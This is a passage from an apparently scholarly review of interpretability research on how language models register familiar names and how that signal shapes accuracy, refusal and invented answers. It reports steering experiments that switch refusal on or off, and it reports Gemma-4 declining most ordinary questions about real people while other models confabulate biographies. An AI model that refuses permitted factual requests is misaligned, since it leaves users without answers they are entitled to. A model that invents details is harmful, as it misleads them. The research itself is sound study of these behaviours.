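A recognition signal could be a simple yes or no. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested whether the activations at a name carry more than that. Their probe, KEEN, reads the last token of the name in a prompt that asks nothing, such as "This document describes Napoleon". It averages the rescaled activations from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network, into a list of numbers z. It then computes

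f(z) = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained the probe to predict the share of questions about a subject that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 67 per cent of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for Washington was 0.67.

The researchers used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects it had not seen in training. In six models, its predictions correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Since all the subjects were real, a probe that could only detect whether a name exists could not have predicted these differences in accuracy. Similar probes predicted the share of correct claims in biographies that two of the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. The activations at a name give a graded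 estimate of how much correct information the model can give about the subject, though a correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation in accuracy.

Wikipedia page views did much worse on the questions, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32. This is partly because Gottesman and Geva used raw counts, and the few subjects with enormous numbers of views weaken a linear correlation. In a footnote, they report that a logarithmic version of popularity reached 0.65 on the biographies by Vicuna 13B, against 0.66 for the KEEN probe. The probe still did better in the other comparisons.

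Some of KEEN's success may also come from detecting what type of thing a subject is. When the researchers converted the activations into vocabulary items before training the probe, "Players", "Senator" and "Movie" were among the items that raised the predicted accuracy. They interpret these as marking areas in which a model knows a lot. However, PopQA asks different questions about films than about politicians, and some are easier than others, so a probe could learn that models do well on films without measuring what a model knows about any one film.

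The researchers then tested whether the score changes when a model learns something. They trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and applied the probe they had already trained. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. The score would rise whether it reflected facts or familiarity, because the paragraphs supply facts about the subject and repeat its name.

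The extra training made the model less accurate on subjects it did not cover, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 such subjects, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied the activations at the subject's name from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping most of the layers between, accuracy returned to within about 0.01 of its original level. The model still held the information but could no longer retrieve it in the normal way. In these cases, the score reflected the information present at the name but not the model's reduced ability to retrieve it.

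KEEN gives only one score per subject, a limit that Gottesman and Geva acknowledge. Their probe might predict that a model will answer 55 per cent of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't show that the model doesn't know which military academy he attended.

### Reading the signal at the end of a question

Researchers study individual questions by moving the probe to the question's last token. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write questions from Chinese and English Wikipedia passages, then sampled five answers to each from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They labelled each question "known" or "unknown" by how consistent the answers were. A linear probe at the last token predicted the label with more than 85 per cent accuracy in most cases. Its accuracy rose quickly from the early to the middle layers, which is consistent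 with the model first having to collect information about the subject.

That figure makes the task look easier than it is. The researchers left out the middle 30 per cent of consistency scores, which removed the hardest cases. Their thresholds were also relative, so the top 35 per cent of scores counted as correct whatever the model's real accuracy was.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) trained similar probes to predict, before a model answered, whether its answer would be correct. They tested three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also worked on other sets of knowledge questions and predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence. They conclude that the signal is not specific to one dataset. But a familiarity signal would carry over too, since recognised names make questions easier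 in any trivia set. The method may also work best for short factual answers. For GPT-OSS-20B reasoning at length, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.64 with a linear probe and 0.76 with a non-linear one.

### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

Brzezinka's Bielik study is a cleaner test of what can be read from the activations at this point. Every prompt asks who or what something is, in one sentence, and only the name varies. The study covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each kind. Famous names were slightly easier to separate from invented ones at the end of the name, but a rare spelling is most likely to disturb the activations there, so Brzezinka based the main results on the prompt's last token.

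The simple statistics mentioned earlier describe how concentrated the activity is among a layer's neurons. Each neuron's share of the activity is its squared activation divided by the total:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

The *inverse participation ratio* is Σ pᵢ², and the *entropy* is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If four neurons share all the activity equally, the ratio is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, and its reciprocal, 4, gives the effective number of active neurons. Concentrated activity gives a high ratio and a low entropy.

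For all four kinds of subject, the better of the two statistics reached the AUROC of 0.95 or more reported earlier. A trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates these scores, but only slightly here. With the labels shuffled and the best layer chosen again each time, 95 per cent of the best scores for athletes fell below about 0.71. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the athletes and tested it on the other half, the average AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97.

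Invented names might stand out because they look odd, so the comparison between famous and obscure athletes, who all have real names, matters more. The statistics separated these two groups with scores of 0.97 to 1.00. They separated obscure from invented athletes less well, at 0.70 to 0.82. If the model knows neither of those groups, a pure measure of familiarity should score near 0.5, so the activations probably also reflect something about the form of the names, or some slight knowledge of the obscure athletes.

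Like the erratic probes described earlier, the statistics poorly predicted whether the model would describe a famous athlete correctly. In the largest model, the better statistic scored only 0.68, about the same as the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer (0.70).

Brzezinka contrasts this with *semantic entropy*, a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. With five answers per athlete, it reached 0.78 to 0.87 at predicting errors in the three larger models. The comparison is unfair because these figures cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, about whom the models were nearly always wrong. A method can do well on that test just by telling famous athletes from the rest, and the activation statistics do this better than semantic entropy.

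A smaller comparison with two Gemma-4 models, which have no special emphasis on Polish, found a weaker signal. Famous and invented names separated at 0.92 or more for cities and writers, but only at 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians. Brzezinka argues that the signal is weaker where the model is less familiar with the names, and notes that the two models gave full and correct descriptions of only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes. These counts are weak support for the argument, because the smallest Bielik model fully described none of those athletes, yet its activations still separated them well from invented ones.

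### Popularity, wording and language

Even the smallest Bielik model separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, so the comparison was too easy to show whether the signal comes in degrees. The follow-up therefore spread its real names over ten bands of page views and tested twelve models. Both studies are preprints by the same author, all the names are Polish, and no model has more than 14 billion parameters.

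The familiarity score correlated with page views in the Polish-adapted Bielik and PLLuM families but hardly at all in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Model size doesn't explain the difference. The correlation rose from 0.35 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.57 in the largest, but only from 0.08 in Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version to 0.11 in its 14-billion-parameter version. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on it, and had a similar effect on Mistral-NeMo.

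The flat scores in Qwen3 and Gemma-4 resemble a yes-or-no signal, since these models separate real from invented names but hardly distinguish popular subjects from obscure ones. Their training data may have contained so little about any of these subjects that the differences are faint. Brzezinka also trained the probe to separate names in the three highest popularity bands from invented ones, so in a model that recognises few of the popular names, the probe may have learned to detect features of real names in general.

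In Bielik-11B, accuracy rose along with the score. The share of correct answers went from 6 per cent in the least popular band to 68 per cent in the most popular. Popularity could raise both the score and accuracy, although in this model and in Qwen3-14B the score still helped to predict errors after page views were controlled for.

Changing the language of a question tests whether the probes depend on its wording. For the four Bielik models and two Gemma-4 models, Brzezinka replaced the Polish words around each name with English ones and left the name unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96 to 101 per cent of their AUROC for distinguishing famous from invented names when tested in the other, but this test reused the names used in training. On new names, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100 per cent and the Gemma-4 probes kept 74 to 93 per cent. The signal in Bielik therefore depends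 little on the language of the question, at least when the name keeps its Polish spelling.

Other wording changes had a larger effect. In the Bielik study, questions about people began "Who is" and questions about cities began "What is". Probes transferred almost perfectly between athletes, writers and musicians, but a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. When Brzezinka used the same neutral question for cities and writers, "What do you know about …?", probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities at 0.999 or better. Transfer from cities to writers remained weaker, at 0.82 to 0.98. Models seem to represent familiarity similarly for different kinds of people, but a probe applied at the end of a question also detects the question's form.

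### Predicting invented names and predicting wrong answers

The follow-up also compared how well the same readings predicted whether a name was real and whether most of five sampled answers about a real subject were wrong. It used 240 real and 80 invented names with the largest model in each family. The table gives the AUROC of the familiarity probe and of semantic entropy for each prediction.

| Model | Probe, invented names | Semantic entropy, invented names | Probe, wrong answers | Semantic entropy, wrong answers |
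|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The probe was clearly better at detecting invented names, though spelling may explain part of its success, since a classifier given only the letters reached 0.79. On wrong answers, the probe's scores varied widely, while semantic entropy stayed between 0.76 and 0.81. MIND, a detector that uses the activations of an answer the model has already generated, scored highest on wrong answers in PLLuM (0.86) and Gemma-4 (0.78). Brzezinka had to adapt MIND for the comparison, and the gap between the best method and the runner-up was not statistically reliable in any model.

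The most useful comparison comes from Bielik-11B. When the target changed from detecting invented names to detecting wrong answers, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.76, while that of semantic entropy rose from 0.75 to 0.81. This would be expected if the probe measures recognition of the name and repeated answers show something about how stable retrieval is. However, the difference between 0.76 and 0.81 is well within the margin of error. The probe's score of 0.76 also doesn't show that it detects particular facts. Every question asked only who or what the subject was, and the subjects ranged from obscure to famous, so a measure of familiarity alone could reach that score.

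The results for Qwen3 and PLLuM rest on very few correct answers. Qwen3-14B was mostly right on only 7 of the 240 real subjects, and PLLuM-12B on 25, so the probe's 0.91 in Qwen3 could easily have been much lower with another sample. Qwen3's activations still distinguished real from invented names fairly well, even though it could describe hardly any of the real ones.

The low figure for Gemma-4 comes from how its answers were marked. Gemma-4 was the only one of the four models that refused to answer, and the judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, counted its refusals as correct about 88 per cent of the time. Most refusals concerned unfamiliar names, so low familiarity appeared to predict correct answers. Without the refusals, Gemma-4 was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 remaining subjects, too few to estimate how well the probe predicts its errors. Familiarity alone does not explain the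 refusals. Gemma-4 declined 52 to 64 per cent of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3 per cent when asked about real cities.

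## How recognising a name switches refusal off

Researchers have used steering to test whether a model's different activations for familiar and unfamiliar names affect whether it answers. In several models, a signal tied to recognising a name helps control refusal, which supports the familiarity explanation. But this link depends on the model's training, and some models have the signal but never refuse.

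### Finding features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions from a very large set. It approximates the activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ(x) dⱼ

where each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ(x) is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the aⱼ are zero for any one token. The resulting directions, called *features*, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers then search among them.

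Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested Gemma 2 on several facts about each, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They labelled a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They accept that some labels are wrong, since a model can guess correctly, or miss the few facts tested when it could answer others about the same subject.

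They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The difference is the feature's separation score, so a feature active on 70 per cent of known names and 10 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.6. To find features that work for every kind of subject, they took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. This gave one feature for known names and one for unknown names. The features that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers.

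The feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On ordinary web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable the tokens were, so they probably don't just reflect the predictability of a name's tokens. A harder test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the unknown-name feature was active on only 53 per cent of the titles, perhaps because many song titles are common phrases or repeat older titles. The known-name feature was active on 6 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76 and 13 per cent.

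### Steering refusal in Gemma 2

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the chat version, which Google had trained partly on examples that encourage refusal. For each kind of subject, they asked 100 questions about unknown ones and counted the replies that contained stock phrases about lacking information. To steer the model, they added a feature's direction, scaled to about twice the size of the activations, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

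Steering Gemma 2 2B by adding the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every question, far more than it did without steering, even when the question was about a famous person. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model correctly gave LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio, but when steered it replied that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces. The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the feature's direction, which made refusals much rarer. This is better evidence than the steering result, because adding a very large amount of a feature can have effects that the feature never has in normal use.

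The known-name feature had less effect. It made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had refused to answer about. But on average it lowered refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering had weaker effects overall in Gemma 2 9B and Llama than in Gemma 2 2B.

The results also depended on the steering strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, was born in Berlin. It declined to answer at strengths of 200, 300 and 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600. The main experiments used strengths between 400 and 550.

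In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. The unknown-name feature weakened this tendency for known names, and the known-name feature strengthened it a little for unknown ones. Familiarity therefore influences what a model says about its knowledge as well as whether it refuses. But the researchers asked only whether the model knew a subject, which familiarity is a reasonable way to judge, and not whether it knew a particular fact about it.

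### The effect on recall

The attention part of each layer consists of several *heads* that work separately, and some heads in later layers extract facts from the subject's name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in Gemma 2 2B raised the scores of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

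Steering with the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name, even for known subjects, while steering with the known-name feature increased it. The researchers compared each feature with ten randomly chosen ones. The increase from the known-name feature was significantly larger than with the random features in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The decrease from the unknown-name feature was significantly larger in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B.

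These attention results complicate the refusal results, because the unknown-name feature could cause refusal in two ways. It might promote refusal directly, or it might keep facts from reaching the end of the prompt, so that the model refuses because it has no facts to answer with. In the second case, refusal would be a response to failed retrieval, which is close to what the rival to the familiarity explanation proposes. The experiments don't show how much each contributes, but they suggest that familiarity and retrievability are linked inside the network, and that a model may have trouble retrieving a stored fact about a subject it barely recognises.

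### Self-knowledge or recognition

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these features are a form of self-knowledge because they represent something about the model's own abilities. Their experiment gives this view some support, since they sorted subjects by what the model could recall rather than by popularity, and the resulting features affected refusal. They add that this self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts.

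These data could all reflect recognition rather than self-knowledge. The labels apply to whole subjects, so a film counts as known even if the model gets two facts about it right and four wrong. The name also comes before the relation in prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", so this method could only find a signal about the subject as a whole. If such a signal is self-knowledge, it resembles a person's sense of having heard of someone.

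In the same study, the researchers also searched for something more specific. They looked at the end of the question in chat models, left out refusals, and selected the features whose activity differed most between right and wrong answers. The best feature in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, reached an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that something is undisclosed or unknown, such as the cause of a fire. A feature at the end of the question could reflect the particular fact requested, but the questions covered both known and unknown subjects, so recognising the subject could account for some or all of the score.

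### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced more of the steps by which a name leads the model to answer or refuse. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing the neurons of its MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token. The graph describes the copy and only suggests how Haiku works, so they tested its predictions by changing features in Haiku itself.

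One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name Haiku did not recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "pickleball". Asked in the usual conversational format, it responded with an apology that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Anthropic had trained Haiku to avoid guessing when it answers as an assistant, and this training evidently doesn't apply when it merely continues text.

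In the conversational version, features related to sport pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but features that the researchers call "can't answer" pushed harder towards an apology. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch on the "can't answer" features, which suggests that Haiku is set to decline before it has processed what the user wants. The name Michael Batkin also activated "unknown name" features, which added to the effect.

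When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated two further groups of features, labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball". On this account, the model answers because recognising a name switches off its tendency to decline.

The results of the interventions mostly matched the graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, but made one up when they activated the same features.

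Contrary to this account, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. Both this study and the one on Gemma 2 2B indicate that recognition affects refusal, but their results differ on which half of the mechanism is easier to manipulate. In Gemma 2 2B, pushing towards "unknown" had a large effect and pushing towards "known" had a small one.

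Some of the features labelled "known answer" were weakly active when Haiku credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, so the label should not be taken literally. Comparing Jordan with Batkin does not show whether Haiku checks for the particular answer or only recognises the name, because it recognises Jordan and can name his sport, but can do neither for Batkin.

### Steering Gemma-4 in both directions

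Brzezinka's steering test on Gemma-4-12B produced the largest effects in both directions. Brzezinka averaged the model's activations for 42 well-known Polish athletes and subtracted the average for 42 obscure and 42 invented ones, which gave a vector pointing from unfamiliar to familiar. Brzezinka then added or subtracted multiples of this vector at one layer while the model answered questions about who these athletes were.

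| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Refusals with steering | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 100% | Towards unfamiliar |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | Towards familiar |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | Towards familiar |

The 73 per cent mentioned earlier is for the obscure and invented athletes combined. After steering removed the refusals, Gemma-4 wrote fluent invented biographies. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal, although they reduced the text to nonsense at the strengths that mattered. This rules out that any large push produces refusals, but some other meaningful direction might work as well.

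Each group had only 42 athletes, so the exact rates are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the initial 24 per cent runs from 14 to 39 per cent. Changes this large are still very unlikely to be due to chance. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it, which is a greater concern because it could exaggerate the effect. A direction computed from only some of the athletes separated the others about as well, but Brzezinka did not test steering on the athletes left out.

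The steering also acted at every position, including each new token of the reply, so although it shows that the direction can control refusal, it doesn't show that the model's initial reading of the name normally does. The direction may also represent more than familiarity, because well-known athletes differ from the others in popularity, and the invented ones may differ in how their names are spelled.

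The model's behaviour without steering partly supports this. Among well-known athletes, Gemma-4 tended to refuse questions about those whose names had lower familiarity scores in its activations (AUROC 0.96). Among obscure and invented athletes, the score hardly predicted refusals (about 0.6), although a probe on later layers predicted them almost perfectly. Brzezinka derived a separate direction from the difference between refused and answered questions about these unfamiliar athletes. Steering away from refusal along this direction at a late layer cut refusals about them from 73 to 36 per cent, but steering towards refusal had no effect for well-known athletes. Gemma-4 may therefore represent familiarity in its middle layers and determine refusal later, using other information as well.

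### Why a signal need not become a policy

Brzezinka steered only Gemma-4, because the other models never refused. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers without a refusal, 400 of them about invented names, even though their activations differed between real and invented names. Gemma-4 refused 44 per cent of the time when asked about real names and 62 per cent when asked about invented ones.

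A network can thus contain a signal of unfamiliarity that has no effect on whether it answers. Learning to predict text does little to connect that signal to refusal, since a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" almost always continues with a sport. Developers have to create the connection in later training, for instance with examples in which the assistant declines. Training on more text is not enough, since further training on Polish made PLLuM's familiarity score more graded but produced no refusals.

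If recognising a name does affect refusal, it may do so only for some subjects. Gemma-4 often refuses questions about people but rarely refuses those about cities, which Brzezinka attributes to a general caution about biographies. It may also be easier to say something harmless about an obscure Polish town than about an obscure Polish writer. Either way, refusals are a poor measure of what a model recognises, because a model that never refuses may still register that a name is unfamiliar, and frequent refusals may be a response to the type of question.

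### Models that answer by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Qwen3-1.7B works in the opposite way to Haiku, attempting an answer unless something prompts it to refuse. On 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, the model gave 235 right answers and 402 wrong ones, and refused 147 times. It refused only questions about things after its supposed knowledge cutoff, and got 156 of the 296 earlier questions wrong. Nearly all the later questions mention a year, and the refusals almost always began with a remark about the model's knowledge cutoff, so the date in the question seems to trigger refusal.

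Kazei also searched 32,768 autoencoder features. Several were associated with the wording of refusals, but none marked invented answers in general. Kazei takes this to mean that the model invents an answer through its normal process of answering, but without the fact it needs. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed a feature that marks invented answers.

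The errors on earlier questions are weaker evidence against default refusal than they appear. One of these questions was who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The subject is familiar even if the answer is hard to recall, so a model like Haiku, in which familiarity suppresses refusal, might also give a wrong answer. Questions about obscure names are a better test, and PopQA contains many of them. On a sample from PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7 per cent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9 per cent. Qwen3-14B also did not refuse on any invented name. Together, these results make a good case that Qwen3 models answer by default.

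Kazei groups Llama with Haiku and Gemma 2 as models that decline by default, but the direct evidence for default refusal is still limited to work on a few Haiku prompts. Llama refused on 97.5 per cent of the later questions that it didn't answer correctly, compared with a little over a third for Qwen3-1.7B, with Gemma 2 2B in between. A high refusal rate doesn't show that refusal is the default. Ferrando and colleagues did not claim that Gemma 2 refuses by default, and their unsteered model invented a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst.

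Training is the most likely reason for these differences, because the three small models had nearly the same overall accuracy. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Kazei finds no equivalent in the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma, although Ferrando and colleagues quote a statement in the Gemma 2 report that some of the model's training data encourages refusals. No experiment has varied this training while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

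Such training might also strengthen the signal itself. On PopQA, Kazei's probe was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than the best question-only classifier at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly. The probe's advantage was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Most of its advantage on Llama remained when Kazei left out refusals. That advantage may not necessarily reflect knowledge of particular answers, since a signal of which names Llama recognises would also help the probe.

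Kazei's steering results show that a reply can begin like a refusal and still answer the question. Steering Qwen3-1.7B's activations once, at the end of the prompt, made it start with the opening words of a refusal on nearly all of 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly. Only 30 per cent of the replies ended as refusals, and in most of the others the model went on to answer. Forcing it to start with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. Refusal counts based on stock phrases, like those of Ferrando and colleagues, could therefore include such replies. The problem seems small in Brzezinka's test, where a second model's labels for 60 replies matched the phrase-based ones in 95 per cent of cases.

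Pushing in the opposite direction, Kazei turned 77 per cent of 30 refusals into wrong answers and almost none into right ones. The same push left at least 93 per cent of already correct answers unchanged. Qwen3-1.7B had refused because of the dates in these questions, and apparently it could not have retrieved the answers to most of them anyway.

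## Made-up details about famous people, works and organisations

If recognising a name suppresses refusal, models should invent details when they recognise a subject but don't know the particular fact requested. The Anthropic researchers who traced refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku found an example when they asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write.

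When Haiku declined the same question about the less well-known Josh Batson, two features for unknown names were active and the "known answer" features were not. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features that the researchers had found with Michael Jordan were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features inhibited the ones that promote refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined. Haiku therefore probably answered partly because it recognised Karpathy.

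This is a single prompt, and the comparison with Batson changes the person but not the kind of fact requested. Haiku may have answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, or because it connects him with research papers in particular. If it declined a question about his grandmother, name recognition alone could not explain why it answered this one. The example also doesn't rule out that Haiku knew a paper Karpathy did write and produced a more famous one instead.

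### Separating two kinds of error

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied such errors on a larger scale. One of their examples is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". This can lead a model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. They call this an *associated* error because it draws on something the model has learned about the subject. If a model gives Portland as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston, it is probably drawing on very little about her, so the error is *unassociated*.

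The researchers used Wikidata to write 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They gave these to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, without any training in conversation or refusal. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

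P and Q are the output probabilities before and after the block, and KL is the same measure of difference used in the formula for susceptibility. The result is zero if blocking the name doesn't change the probabilities. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated. Mistral's figures were similar. The dividing line between the two kinds of error is the average for correct answers, which is a high threshold because some correct answers fall below it too. An "unassociated" error can therefore still draw on the subject to some extent.

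The test also can't distinguish a learned association from a guess based on the form of the name, such as an Italian first name for the father of someone with an Italian surname. But a model can make such guesses from obscure names too, and associated errors were very rare for those names. The table gives Llama's results for the lowest and highest of three popularity bands, which Cheang and colleagues defined by Wikipedia page views.

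| Llama's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Errors fell from 95 to 48 per cent of answers between these bands, while associated errors became much more common. Cheang and colleagues point out that associated errors may be a substantial part of the errors people meet in practice if they mostly ask about popular subjects. Unassociated errors were still more than twice as common as associated ones in the top band. A model can recognise a famous person and still guess a relative's name without using much of what it has learned about that person.

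### Errors that look like recall

Inside Llama, associated errors resembled correct answers. Corrupting the activations at the subject's name, or at the end of the prompt, affected both similarly and had much weaker effects on unassociated errors. The activations at the name were about equally large for correct answers and associated errors, but roughly 5 per cent smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The flow of attention from the name was also similar, but this is less informative because the researchers had used attention to sort the errors.

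In every group, activations at the end of the prompt were similar across prompts at first, with an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means that two sets of activations point in the same direction. By layer 25, the average had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. This is probably because a recognised name adds a lot of information specific to that person, whereas an unrecognised name leaves mostly the wording that the prompts share.

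This resemblance makes associated errors hard to detect. For each kind of error, the researchers tested detectors on 200 correct answers and 200 errors, repeating this with five random splits of the data. The table gives the average AUROC for Llama. The last row comes from a smaller test, in which the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and scored how well the answers agreed.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
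|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Page views detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, so a detector can succeed on these errors largely by identifying obscure subjects. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. However, their sorting method contributes to the contrast between associated and unassociated errors, because it classes errors as associated when their dependence on the subject's name most resembles that of correct answers.

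The results for associated errors also give an unplanned control for popularity. Page views did not help detect these errors, but the probe at the last token still scored 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so something other than popularity weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. That may not be access to the answer. If Llama gets dates of birth right more often than mothers' names, a probe could beat guessing by learning which relation is in the prompt. The probe at the subject's name could do the same, since the relation comes before the name in prompts such as "The name of the father of … is".

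### What a model learns from refusal training

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions, using 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new questions, the model declined 82 per cent of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated ones. It declined about the same share, 29.5 per cent, of questions it had previously answered correctly.

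This is what we would expect if the model had learned to decline when it draws little on what it knows about the subject. Such a rule makes it decline some questions it would have answered correctly, and doesn't help it tell errors from correct answers about people it recognises well. Training on associated errors instead worked badly, with refusal rates of only 33 per cent for new associated errors and 23.5 per cent for unassociated ones. The researchers attribute this to the activations behind associated errors, which vary too much for the model to learn a common pattern. Each version had only one round of light training on its examples, so longer training or more examples might produce a better rule.

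### How common facts displace rarer ones

The wrong answer in an associated error may come from a more common fact about the same subject. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, named this effect *knowledge overshadowing*. When a question contains several conditions, one that is common in training can outweigh another, so the model answers as if that other condition were absent. Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), gives the example of a model that is asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answers "Kim Jong Un", because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

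The follow-up measures this effect with pairs of facts that share some wording, X. In the common fact, X and a distinctive part a lead to the answer y. In the rare fact, X and a different part b lead to another answer. Overshadowing occurs when X and b produce y:

R = P(y | X, b) / P(y | X, a)

R is close to zero if the model keeps the facts apart, and 1 if it gives the common answer equally often in both cases. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of random tokens, with the common fact between 2 and 100 times as frequent as the rare one. They found that

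R = α log(r / r₀)

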